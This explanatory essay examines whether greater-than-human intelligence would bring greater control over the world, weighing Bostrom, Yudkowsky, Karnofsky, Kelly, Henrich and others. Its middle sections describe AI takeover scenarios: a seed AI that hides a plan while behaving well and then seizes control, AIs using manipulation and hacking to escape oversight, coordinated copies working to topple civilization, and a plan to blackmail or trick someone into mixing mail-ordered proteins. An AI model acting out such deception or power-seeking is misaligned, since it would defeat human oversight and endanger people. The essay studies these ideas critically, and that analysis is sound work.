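# Does greater-than-human intelligence bring greater control over the world and more powerful technology?

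## The claim and what its terms mean

Many writers on the future of artificial intelligence hold that a mind smarter than any human would also have more control over the world, and would soon have far more powerful technology. This claim underlies most accounts of a technological Singularity, a hypothetical period in which superhuman minds appear and change becomes very fast or hard to foresee. The claim connects two things, either of which can change without the other. The first is thinking, which includes learning, reasoning, planning and inventing. The second is what happens outside the thinker, such as which machines people build, which diseases disappear and who yields in a conflict.

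I. J. Good, a British statistician, put forward the best-known early version of the claim in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's reasoning supports better designs, but his conclusion also requires that the designs get built and work. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, offered a reason for the missing step. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) points out that animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, where "the world acts as its own simulator", while people run what-ifs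 in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would bring, within a century, developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever. This works only so far as simulation can replace trials in the world, because even a fast mind has to wait for the results of a real trial.

Superintelligence means a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Vinge distinguished a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster ("weak superhumanity") from one that thinks better ("strong superhumanity"). He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. People disagree about whether superintelligence will ever arrive, and Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the forecasts rest on undersupported assumptions about growth. But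 the claim about control concerns what happens once such minds exist, so the way to test it is to assume they exist and ask what else they need before their thoughts change anything.

### What the claim could mean

Control is the ability to bring about chosen states of the world reliably, including against resistance. "Greater intelligence brings greater control" could then mean at least three things:

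- **Necessity:** any increase in intelligence brings an increase in control, for every mind in every situation.
- **Proportion:** control rises in step with intelligence, so that a mind ten times as intelligent has about ten times the control.
- **Tendency:** in the situations where minds actually find themselves, the more intelligent ones usually have more control.

Greater intelligence does not necessarily bring greater control, since a prisoner can be much cleverer than the guard. The claim that it tends to bring greater control allows for such exceptions, but it supports only modest forecasts, because it could be true even if a superintelligence had only slightly more influence than a good government department. The dramatic forecasts need something closer to the claim that control grows in proportion to intelligence.

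To say that control grows in proportion to intelligence, we need a scale for each, and neither has an agreed one. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, notes that if an argument about growing intelligence succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The proportional reading makes sense only for results we can measure, such as new drugs per year or the cost of lifting a kilogram into orbit.

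For results like these, the *returns to intelligence* are how much more of the result a given increase in intelligence yields, with everything else held fixed. If *C* = *f*(*I*, *R*), where *C* is the amount of the result, *I* is intelligence, and *R* is everything else that goes into it (money, tools, data, time, other people's help), then the returns to intelligence are the partial derivative ∂*f*/∂*I*. As a toy example, suppose *C* = *I*^a × *R*^b. If a = 1, ten times the intelligence gives ten times the result, which is the proportional reading. If a = 0.1, ten times the intelligence gives about 26 percent more, and a thousandfold increase only about doubles the result. Nobody has measured a for minds far above our own, and it surely differs from one task to another.

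The phrase "everything else held fixed" matters a great deal here, because a smarter mind may use its intelligence to get more of everything else. The total effect has two terms:

d*C*/d*I* = ∂*f*/∂*I* + (∂*f*/∂*R*) × (d*R*/d*I*)

The first term is the gain from better thinking with the laboratory, budget and staff that the mind already has. The second is the gain from using better thinking to acquire more of them. Showing that extra intelligence adds little inside one laboratory limits only the first term. Anyone who relies on the second term to defend the claim needs to explain how the mind gets the other laboratories, and from whom.

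The speed of the gain is separate from its final size. A superintelligence might eventually command technology far beyond ours but take a century to develop it. Vinge discussed a mind that thinks a million times faster than its captors. A one-day laboratory experiment lasts about 2,700 years of that mind's time. The mind may learn a great deal from the experiment, but thinking faster does not make the result arrive sooner.

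It also matters whether the claim concerns one mind or many. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He uses it to show that speed and numbers alone could produce something close to superintelligence, without better ways of thinking. This seems right about thinking, but the Manhattan Project also employed more than a hundred thousand people, most of whom built and ran the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. Their work would have taken about as long even if the geniuses had finished theirs in a second, except where better designs made the plants easier to build.

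### Making the claim true by definition

A writer can also make the claim true by choosing a suitable definition of intelligence. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. The agent's intelligence is therefore a weighted sum of its expected rewards, with simpler environments given more weight.

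If this is what intelligence means, then "more intelligent agents are better at getting what they aim for" is nearly a tautology. It isn't quite one, because a higher score across all environments doesn't guarantee a higher score in the one we live in. Also, in an environment where the agent's actions have almost no effect, such as a sealed room, a brilliant agent and a dull one collect nearly the same reward.

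Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) use a related definition from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources used. Optimization power is the ability to shape the world according to one's preferences, so success in the world is again part of the meaning. But this definition works against the strong forms of the claim, because it makes optimization power equal to intelligence times resources. An agent whose intelligence grew tenfold while its resources fell to a tenth would have the same power over the world as before.

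Either definition is fine as long as an argument doesn't switch from one to the other. Suppose a machine outperforms every human expert in mathematics and in every other field that people can test with written problems. It is superintelligent in the sense of reasoning skill. Nobody knows whether it is superintelligent in the sense of achieving goals across many environments until it has tried to achieve them, or until someone has shown that the reasoning carries over. A person who calls the machine superintelligent because of its test results, and then concludes that it can get what it wants because superintelligent agents can, has assumed what they needed to show. Here "intelligence" therefore means the ability to learn, reason, plan and invent, and doesn't include success in the world, so the claim is empirical and could be false.

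### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think the word "intelligence" has confused the whole subject and that what matters is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Their main evidence is that modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet and its climate because of the knowledge, tools and technology they have gained since.

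Narayanan and Kapoor describe the usual worry about AI as a causal chain in which AI systems become more capable, the more capable systems acquire power, and people lose control. They accept that capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but they dispute the link from capability to power. They say that people who worry about superintelligence see no hope of breaking that link and so concentrate on alignment, which means making sure that powerful systems don't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather break the link, with measures such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access. If they are right that such measures can work, then how much power a capable system has depends partly on the people around it.

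The historical comparison shows that power can grow enormously while the brain stays much the same. This doesn't mean that intelligence contributes little to power, because biological intelligence hardly varies in the comparison, and the effect of a factor can't be measured if the factor doesn't vary. The climate example also shows that power in this sense differs from control. People have modified the climate, but few of them chose to, and they are finding it hard to stop. By the definition of control given earlier, they have great power over the climate but very little control, and a superintelligence could be in the same position.

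A sceptic's position can also be made true by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor write that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. If people can always direct the AI and understand enough of what it produces, this is true almost by definition, since whatever the AI can do counts as something its users can do. Vinge assumed the opposite, writing that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Defining intelligence does not settle this disagreement, which is about who would direct whom.

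### The link as a premise of its own

Chalmers is unusually explicit that the step from intelligence to other abilities needs its own defence. He states the argument for an intelligence explosion without the word "intelligence", using two capacities that he calls G and H. A system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G; programming ability might be an example. H is a capacity that people care about, and a large enough increase in G can always produce a certain small increase in H. If people can build a system with more G than their own, then G explodes and H increases with it, unless something intervenes.

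Chalmers then lists capacities that might serve as H, including doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. Many or most of these don't amplify themselves, so they explode only to the extent that they correlate with a capacity that does. He says that whether the correlation holds for each one is a substantive question, and he finds it more plausible for science than for happiness. He adds that correlations found among humans may not carry over to artificial systems.

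Chalmers's condition on H allows each step in H to require a larger increase in G than the step before. Suppose that every one percent gain in the ability to cure diseases required a doubling of G. If G grew without limit, the ability to cure diseases would too. But if G stopped at a thousand times the human level, which is about ten doublings, that ability would have improved by only about a tenth. Superintelligence implies a very high G, but not an infinite one. So even for someone who accepts Chalmers's whole argument, it matters how much H improves with each increase in G.

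Extending the argument to control raises a further difficulty. Chalmers's conclusions all hold "absent defeaters", and in his reply to commentators he counts catastrophes and shortages of resources among the defeaters. That is reasonable for a claim about what a mind has the capacity to create. But a claim about how much control the mind has can't treat a shortage of resources as outside interference, because whether the mind can get the resources is a large part of what people are arguing about.

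The same reply contains a parody of Good's argument. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley defined a "superteacher" as one who teaches better than every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and that the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. He allows that AI design may differ from teaching in these respects. Better thinking may likewise not bring proportionally better technology, and Good's argument alone doesn't settle whether it would.

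### The exchange of 1998

Most of the practical objections came early. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, asking 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on a mailing list for two weeks in September.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, wrote the opening comment. He proposed that every singularity meets a "resistive term": nothing works perfectly, and glitches and failures of power or support will interrupt any group that pulls ahead of the rest. He thought such a group's ideas might go beyond our horizon, but its command of physical power would still depend on dealing with everybody else. Vinge accepted most of this and disputed only the last point. He found it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and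 would not especially depend on the people left behind. He may be right, but the first parts of that infrastructure would have to come from mines, power stations and factories that other people run. The two men differ on how long the dependence would last, and neither gave an estimate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if superintelligence arrived without nanotechnology, or nanotechnology without superintelligence. By nanotechnology he meant mature molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building objects in which molecule-sized machines place atoms or molecules. He expected either one to lead fairly soon to the other. With nanotechnology alone, he expected very fast progress by today's standards but no singularity, because designing complex machines would remain hugely difficult and it would take several years before most things were made that way. With superintelligence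 alone, he thought a singularity might still happen, but without the most radical possibilities, such as turning the Earth into a giant computer in a few days. He wrote that important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, especially if experiences and intelligent processing count among those features. Counting them makes the claim much easier to satisfy, because a machine's own remarkable thoughts would then be a change in the world even if nothing outside the machine had changed.

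Max More, another philosopher, made the most detailed case for delay, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a very fast human-level mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change the world drastically, a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, corporations and other agents, and it would mostly have to work at their slower pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to redesign their processes. He thought the outcome depended on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed humans, and that one or a few would make little difference to overall development.

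His argument is a stronger case for limits on how fast superintelligent minds would gain control than for limits on how much they would end up with. It doesn't rule out their having enormous control after some decades, and he did expect progress to accelerate. He also treated money and cooperation mainly as burdens on a superintelligence, though it might be unusually good at obtaining them. He said little about that ability, which is the second term in the formula above. Vinge still thought the transition would be extremely fast, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

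In his own comment, Hanson distinguished a one-time gain from lasting faster growth. If smarter or faster minds make some calculations cheaper, the cost of certain kinds of production falls once and world output jumps once, but output doesn't necessarily grow faster from then on. He also observed that engineers had become much "smarter" over the decades with the help of computers, while computer chips had kept improving at about the same rate because the design problems got harder as the engineers got better.

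The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would dominate. He remarked that Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent beings may lack either the wish or the ability to extend their dominance to every part of other people's lives. Of these, only a lack of ability would be evidence against the claim, because a mind that could take control but doesn't want to still has the ability. Nielsen also gave examples of things that no mind could do, however intelligent, such as solving certain computational problems efficiently. Vinge had suggested that after the Singularity any goal that humans could state, and whose success they could objectively measure, might be attainable, but he conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that are not.

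### From thought to effect

Most of these objections concern a particular step between thinking of a change to the world and making it. For example, a superintelligence trying to eradicate malaria would first have to learn how the parasite, the mosquito and the human immune system behave, and some of the facts it needs may not be recorded anywhere. The writer Kevin Kelly called the belief that thinking alone could fill such gaps "thinkism". The superintelligence would then have to predict the effects of a drug or a change to the mosquito, in a system where small errors may grow until the forecast is worthless. Its design would have to be physically possible. Finally, it would have to build what it designed, which requires materials, tools, factories and trials that each take time.

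Any of these stages may contain a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process because more thinking does not speed it up. A mind that designs a vaccine in a minute still has no vaccine if the only suitable factory is busy for two years. But it might design a vaccine that doesn't need that factory, so a bottleneck that stops human engineers may not stop a superintelligence.

The malaria project also needs people to pay for it, ministries to permit it, and nurses to carry the doses to villages. Among humans, the cleverest person is often not the one who makes decisions about funding and permission, a puzzle that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written about. A superintelligence without money or official authority would have to persuade the people who have them, or act through whatever computer networks it could reach.

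## The case that greater intelligence brings greater power

People who expect a superintelligence to get whatever money and help it lacks usually begin by comparing humans with other animals. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends more on people than on themselves. If human intelligence explains this, a mind far more intelligent than ours might have similar power over us.

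### Humans and other animals

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known version of the comparison in 2007, in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He describes the world five million years ago, when predators had teeth and claws, their prey had shells, horns and venom, and no species was winning. The ancestors of humans had none of these weapons. Their fingers were too weak to break a tree, their bodies could not get hot enough to melt metal, and they had no way of handling DNA. Their descendants, with the same soft fingers, flew across continents sooner than the ten million years that an observer who had seen only natural selection would have expected.

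Much of the essay is about resources. People often told Yudkowsky that intelligence is no match for a gun, or asked where an AI would get money. He replies that people invented both guns and money, so these resources are themselves partly products of intelligence. This is a good reply to the claim that thought can't produce resources. It is less useful as a forecast, because people would already own the banks, mines and guns when a new AI arrived. The AI could buy things from these owners, which no early human could do, but the owners could also refuse or fight back.

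He also argues that one general ability can serve for very different feats. Human brains cured smallpox, built airplanes and cultivated wheat, although evolution had not selected them for any of these tasks. By the same reasoning, a single machine might both cure cancer and settle the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. That promise sounds absurd to most people because they imagine that each feat needs its own trick.

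Nick Bostrom starts from the same comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the argument to a wide audience. It can be laid out like this:

1. Humans have far more control over the world than any other animal.
2. They have it because of mental abilities that other animals lack, or have to a much smaller degree.
3. A superintelligence would exceed humans in these abilities by at least as much as humans exceed other animals.
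4. A further gain in these abilities would bring a further gain in control, of roughly the same size.
5. So a superintelligence could have far more control over the world than humans have, including control over humans.

Bostrom words his conclusion as a possibility: such a machine could become extremely powerful, perhaps beyond our control.

The third premise claims more than the definition of superintelligence does, since a mind could far exceed the best humans and still be closer to them than they are to chimpanzees. Miles Brundage (2015) explains in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that Bostrom expects a larger gap because he thinks humans are merely the dumbest animals capable of building a global community. On this view, civilization began about as soon as any species was able to start one, and nothing suggests that thinking can't get much better than it was then. The best possible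 performance would therefore be far above the best human performance. Borrowing an image from Yudkowsky, Bostrom also says that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

The second and fourth premises are harder to defend, and most of the objections later in this section concern them. But even if all four are true, the argument leaves out how a machine would use its thinking to gain control.

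### How one ability could bring the others

In his sixth chapter, Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter most to a machine trying to take control. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarizes them along these lines:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself smarter
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opponents
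- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing computers and money, and again for escaping
- technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance and space transport
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on everything else

A machine would not need all six abilities at the start. If it were good enough at AI research, it could build itself the social skills it lacked. A commenter on Grace's post suggests that a brilliant manipulator could get human researchers to improve it, and that a machine with ordinary social skills could do the same if it earned or stole a great deal of money. In Bostrom's takeover story, researchers build a "seed" AI that gets steadily better at improving itself, until it does most of that work and acquires whatever abilities it was missing. It then makes a long-term plan in secret while behaving well,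 and carries out the plan openly once nobody can stop it.

Having several routes to power matters because a defender has to block all of them. As an invented example, suppose a route has four steps, each with a 70 percent chance of working. The route as a whole then works about 24 percent of the time. With five independent routes like this, the chance that at least one works is about 75 percent. But if all five share a step, such as needing a factory that people control, the chance drops to about 61 percent, and adding more routes can never raise it above 70 percent. So anyone who argues from the number of routes also has to show that they don't all pass through the same bottleneck.

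Bostrom calls these abilities "superpowers", and Grace explains that an ability counts as one only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. A machine with a superpower in technology research would invent more than all the world's laboratories put together. Such a machine could plausibly become very powerful, but it is much harder to show that a machine smarter than any single person would have even one superpower, because it would be competing with billions of people, their computers and their organizations.

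### Speed, copies and shared learning

Machines may gain power partly because one program can do the work of many people. Some advantages of digital minds would apply even to a program that reasons no better than a competent professional. Grace's *Superintelligence 5*, on an earlier chapter of Bostrom's book, lists several of them. Computer components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. The skull limits the size of a brain, while people can keep adding hardware to a computer. Software is also easy to copy, and some kinds of program could share memories, so that all the copies would soon know what one had learned. A human expert, by contrast, takes 20 to 30 years to train and can teach only part of what they know.

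Having more workers is not equivalent to having faster ones. Grace gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one person would. Copies help most when the work divides into parts that can be done at the same time.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies there might be. His post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, assumes a single AI system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and that appears around 2036. Developers first have to train such a system, which takes an enormous amount of computation, and running it afterwards takes far less. So whoever trained it could use the same amount of computation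 to run a great many copies:

copies × years = training computation / (computation per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague who had estimated the computing needs of advanced AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations per second for each running copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the result is

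10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^8

or about 300 million copies running for a year. Karnofsky compares this with the workforce of Google or Intel, which is less than a thousandth as large, and with the world's working-age population of about five billion, of which it would be 5 to 10 percent. He expects the number to grow from there, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could find ways of running more copies on each one.

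This rough estimate was made in 2022 about a system that did not exist, and it depends entirely on the ratio between two uncertain numbers, the computation needed to train the system and the computation needed to run each copy. If training took a thousandth as much computation and running each copy took the same amount, there would be about 300,000 copies. It is also uncertain whether a developer could afford to run them. In 2021 a dollar bought roughly 10^17 operations, and at that price the training alone would have cost 10 trillion dollars. A developer who rented the computers and spent everything on training would have no money left to run the copies, although investors who had funded the training when success was uncertain would presumably pay again once it had worked.

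Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this number of copies fits the projected size of computer clusters by about 2027. A million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. Amodei adds that the physical world, or the software the copies work with, may respond too slowly for them to make full use of this speed.

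*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who all arrived within about a year, or that these workers would be useful outside the sectors that can absorb large numbers of knowledge workers. The history of science gives this doubt some support. Phil Goetz, a reader of Grace's post, counted significant advances in four published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames organization, because scientists can't read or even notice most of what other scientists produce. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, thinks the easy discoveries came first. The earliest experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but within several years a publishable experiment in the field was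 extremely difficult.

Goetz's count is informal, and lists of great advances probably include only a limited number per century, which would exaggerate the decline. But the two explanations for the decline have different consequences for machines. If the cause is that scientists can't keep up with each other's work, copies of an AI with shared memories might largely avoid it. If the cause is that the remaining problems are harder, the copies would face the same problems we do, and a thousand times as many researchers might make only a few times as many discoveries.

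Karnofsky's main conclusion, however, is about conflict, and it doesn't require the copies to make great discoveries. He asks the reader to imagine a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. He says we would be right to worry about them, so we should worry equally about a population of AIs with the same aim. For the sake of argument, he assumes that the AIs share this aim and coordinate. The number of copies makes up for a lack of genius only under this assumption, because otherwise many of the copies would be working for people who wanted to stop the others.

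### The mail-order nanotechnology scenario

The most famous story of how a single machine could quickly gain power by thinking comes from a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Muehlhauser and Salamon, Bostrom and many others have since discussed versions of it. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human and has an internet connection but no laboratory. It aims to obtain molecular manufacturing, because molecule-sized machines would work quickly and could make more of themselves.

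The plan relies on proteins, which are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes. The sequence of a piece of DNA determines the order of the molecules in the chain, and the protein's shape largely determines what it does in a cell. The table lists each step of the plan and the stage between thought and effect that must go well for that step to work.

| Step | Stage and assumption |
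| --- | --- |
| The machine learns to predict protein folding well enough to write DNA sequences for proteins that do particular jobs. | Learning, predicting and designing: published knowledge and calculation are enough, without new experiments. |
| It emails the sequences to commercial laboratories that make such molecules and deliver them by courier. | Building: existing laboratories can make what it needs, and will accept the order. |
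| It pays, blackmails or tricks someone into receiving the vials and mixing the contents. | Getting others to act: one person does as instructed and nobody intervenes. |
| The proteins assemble into a primitive molecular machine that takes instructions, perhaps as vibrations from a loudspeaker attached to the beaker. | Predicting and building: the design works in a real beaker, on the first attempt or soon after. |
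| This machine builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until the AI has molecular manufacturing. | Designing and building: such machines are physically possible, and each can make the next. |

Yudkowsky supposed that the whole plan might take about a week from the time the machine solved protein folding. He mentioned that some laboratories of the period advertised a turnaround of 72 hours, which would allow only two orders in a week. The machine would think so fast that each wait would give it the equivalent of thousands of years to think, but it would have few chances to test its ideas and correct mistakes. The plan could therefore be finished in a week only if calculation replaced nearly all of the trial and error that chemists rely on. If the machine needed fifty orders, one after another, the plan would take about five months, which is still very fast, provided that the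 machine learned enough from each failure to improve the next attempt.

The first step has partly come true. In late 2020 the London company DeepMind announced a system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence with great accuracy, and *AI Mostly Solves Protein Folding* (2020) describes the problem as mostly solved. The scenario requires the reverse, finding a sequence that will do a particular job among many other molecules. Researchers have since designed new proteins with AI, but nobody has used them to achieve molecular manufacturing. This is only weak evidence against the scenario, because a superintelligence might succeed where people using a specialized program have not. It does show that protein folding was not the only obstacle. Scientists also disagree about whether the last step is possible.

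Yudkowsky presented the plan as just something he had thought of, not as a forecast. He wrote that a smarter mind with thousands of years to think would find something better, and that the real challenge is to chain capabilities together. He compared this to an attack on a computer, in which an intruder combines several small weaknesses to gain full access and tries another way in whenever one fails. His general claim is therefore hard to refute, because showing that one step fails rules out only one path. But the detailed story also gives the general claim very little support. If every step may be replaced with something nobody has thought of, the reason to believe in the outcome has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the record of what intelligence has done before.

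### One case among many species

That record consists mostly of the comparison with other animals, which provides less evidence than it seems to. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that humans and chimpanzees are a sample of one. Chimpanzees also live alongside leopards and lions, which are presumably less intelligent but quite often kill them. Its author, who disclaims any expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the rest.

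Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, makes a similar point in a review of Bostrom's book that Grace quotes. Bostrom stresses that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power. Davis responds that the much larger increase before humans, from the smallest brains to those of apes, had no such effect. He says we should worry if a superintelligence would be to us as we are to a mouse, but asks what would follow if it were to us as an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant is far more intelligent than a mouse but doesn't run the lives of mice. MIRI's reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, objects that Davis overstates several of Bostrom's views. It correctly notes, for instance, that Bostrom never says intelligence can be infinite or bring omnipotence, but this doesn't address the elephant comparison.

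These examples suggest that control doesn't rise smoothly with intelligence. There seems to have been a threshold somewhere between apes and humans, and gains in intelligence below it added little control. A superintelligence might cross another such threshold, or it might just be further above the one we have already crossed. The fourth premise assumes it would cross another, but we can't tell from one known threshold whether there is a second.

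In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a later paper on how much a mind gains by investing in its own improvement, Yudkowsky treats the evolution of our ancestors as one kind of evidence. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so brains probably would not have kept growing for millions of years unless the benefits of the extra tissue continued to outweigh the energy it used. This is a reason to doubt that greater intelligence had stopped being useful by the time humans appeared. But natural selection favors traits that increase the number of surviving offspring, and a slightly cleverer ancestor could have had more offspring without gaining much control over the world.

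Even in a direct contest, the better thinker can lose. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly commits to going straight, perhaps by throwing away the steering wheel, a rational opponent will swerve, and the committed driver wins without any further thinking. The commenter adds that arguments for superhuman AI often use chess and Go as models. In those games one side's gain is always the other's loss, whereas in most real conflicts, the commenter says, both sides can lose.

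### Brains or culture

Another objection is to the second premise, that humans owe their control to their mental abilities. David Chapman, a writer with a background in AI research, credits accumulated knowledge instead, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. He argues in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. The dates support his argument. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, while farming is about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000, so people with roughly our brains spent well over 90 percent of their history without farms, cities or books.

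Chapman exaggerates how weak early humans were. A reader of Grace's post points out that Stone Age people spread over most of the planet, which chimpanzees never did, because they had fire, clothing and stone tools. But people learned how to make and use these things from other people. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich builds a theory on this fact in *The Secret of Our Success*. The economist Brad DeLong sums it up in *What is man that thou art mindful* by saying that we are not that much smarter than other apes, but we mature much more slowly, so our brains stay flexible for longer and can absorb a huge amount of what earlier generations found out.

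Henrich supports the theory with cases in which a population lost knowledge but remained as intelligent as before. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Polar Inuit of north-western Greenland and killed many of the older people, who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors badly needed these things and had presumably seen them in use, but failed to reinvent them. Their numbers shrank for about forty years, until a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make them again. If intelligence alone produced technology, the survivors should have been able to work out what their elders had known.

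An experiment supports the same conclusion. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. In the physical tests, the subjects had to keep track of a hidden reward, compare quantities or choose a tool that would work. The others were social tests, such as copying a solution someone had just shown them or following a person's gaze. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right, and the orangutans 59 percent. On the social tests, the children got about 74 percent right, and both kinds of ape got 33 to 36 percent.

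So before school has had any effect, children are about as good as chimpanzees at physical problems and much better at learning from others. The gap may be somewhat smaller than the scores suggest, because human experimenters ran the social tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species. Many of the chimpanzees were also much older than the children. Human adults reason about physical problems far better than any ape, but they have had decades of other people's teaching, to which Henrich attributes the difference.

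The usual reply is that culture depends on intelligence too. Chimpanzees live in groups and watch each other, but little of what one of them discovers outlasts it. Learning is part of intelligence, including the ability to copy a long procedure or follow a teacher's intention. Culture and biology also shaped each other. *Limits to Learning*, another LessWrong post, describes how cooking reduced the need for strong jaws and long digestive tracts, and how having more to learn favoured a longer childhood. If each drove the other's development, it makes little sense to ask which one gave humans their power.

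Bostrom's argument, as Grace paraphrases it, is that slightly better mental faculties let humans transmit culture better, which made them successful. She asks why we should then treat general intelligence as the key, when the improvement might have been specific to storing and passing on information. She thinks human history mainly suggests that transmitting culture with more bandwidth, better storage and better retrieval of relevant facts would be very powerful.

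Computers are very good at all of these. An AI model takes in more text during training than a person could read in many lifetimes, and its copies can start with everything it has learned. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak because only a few people knew how to make it, but a program with a million backups is very unlikely to lose knowledge that way. So if Henrich is right, the objection weakens the argument from individual genius but strengthens the one from copying and shared learning. A mind that could accumulate knowledge much faster than humanity does could gain a great deal of power without being far cleverer than Einstein.

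Some commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubt that AI would repeat the leap from apes to humans. One argues that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, so a machine could differ from us only in speed. Speed could still matter enormously, since a society that made a thousand years of progress in ten would be very hard for its neighbours to resist. But the machine would have to make that progress itself rather than just absorb ours. Another commenter doubts that a modern language model could have done much in 1950, even if someone had had the computers and code for it, because there was no internet for it to learn from. People filled the internet with what they and their ancestors had found out, much of it by trying things and seeing what happened. A million copies of a model could share a new result almost instantly, but only after one of them had obtained it.

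## Why discovery needs data and experiments

Kevin Kelly argued in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, that getting results from the world is the slow part of discovery, and that no amount of intelligence would make it instant. He thought "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared on the internet. He was responding to people who expected such an AI to have molecular machines within days by ordering proteins through the mail. In his view, they confuse intelligence with work, a mistake he calls "thinkism".

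Kelly says that some of the facts a discovery needs aren't written down anywhere. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because biologists haven't yet made enough of the right observations. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments also take time. A cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, so an experiment on living things takes days, months or years, however quickly the experimenter thinks.

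Kelly expects people to simulate cells one day, but he says they will still need slow experiments on real cells to test the simulation. In a later essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he adds that a simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out. That is true, but the omission is often harmless. An astronomer can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead in a fraction of a second, while leaving out nearly everything about the Earth and the Moon except their masses, positions and motions. Astronomers know what they can leave out because they have centuries of observations to check against, but biologists don't yet know this for most of what happens in a cell. So Kelly's point applies mainly to systems that people don't understand well, and it weakens as they learn more.

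Kelly allows that a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, and would ask questions that no human would ask. His argument is therefore only against instant results. He also suggests that thinking may be only a small part of science, which would be a much stronger objection, but he doesn't say how to measure its share. He tells readers they can relax, but it isn't clear that they should, even if results took ten years instead of a day.

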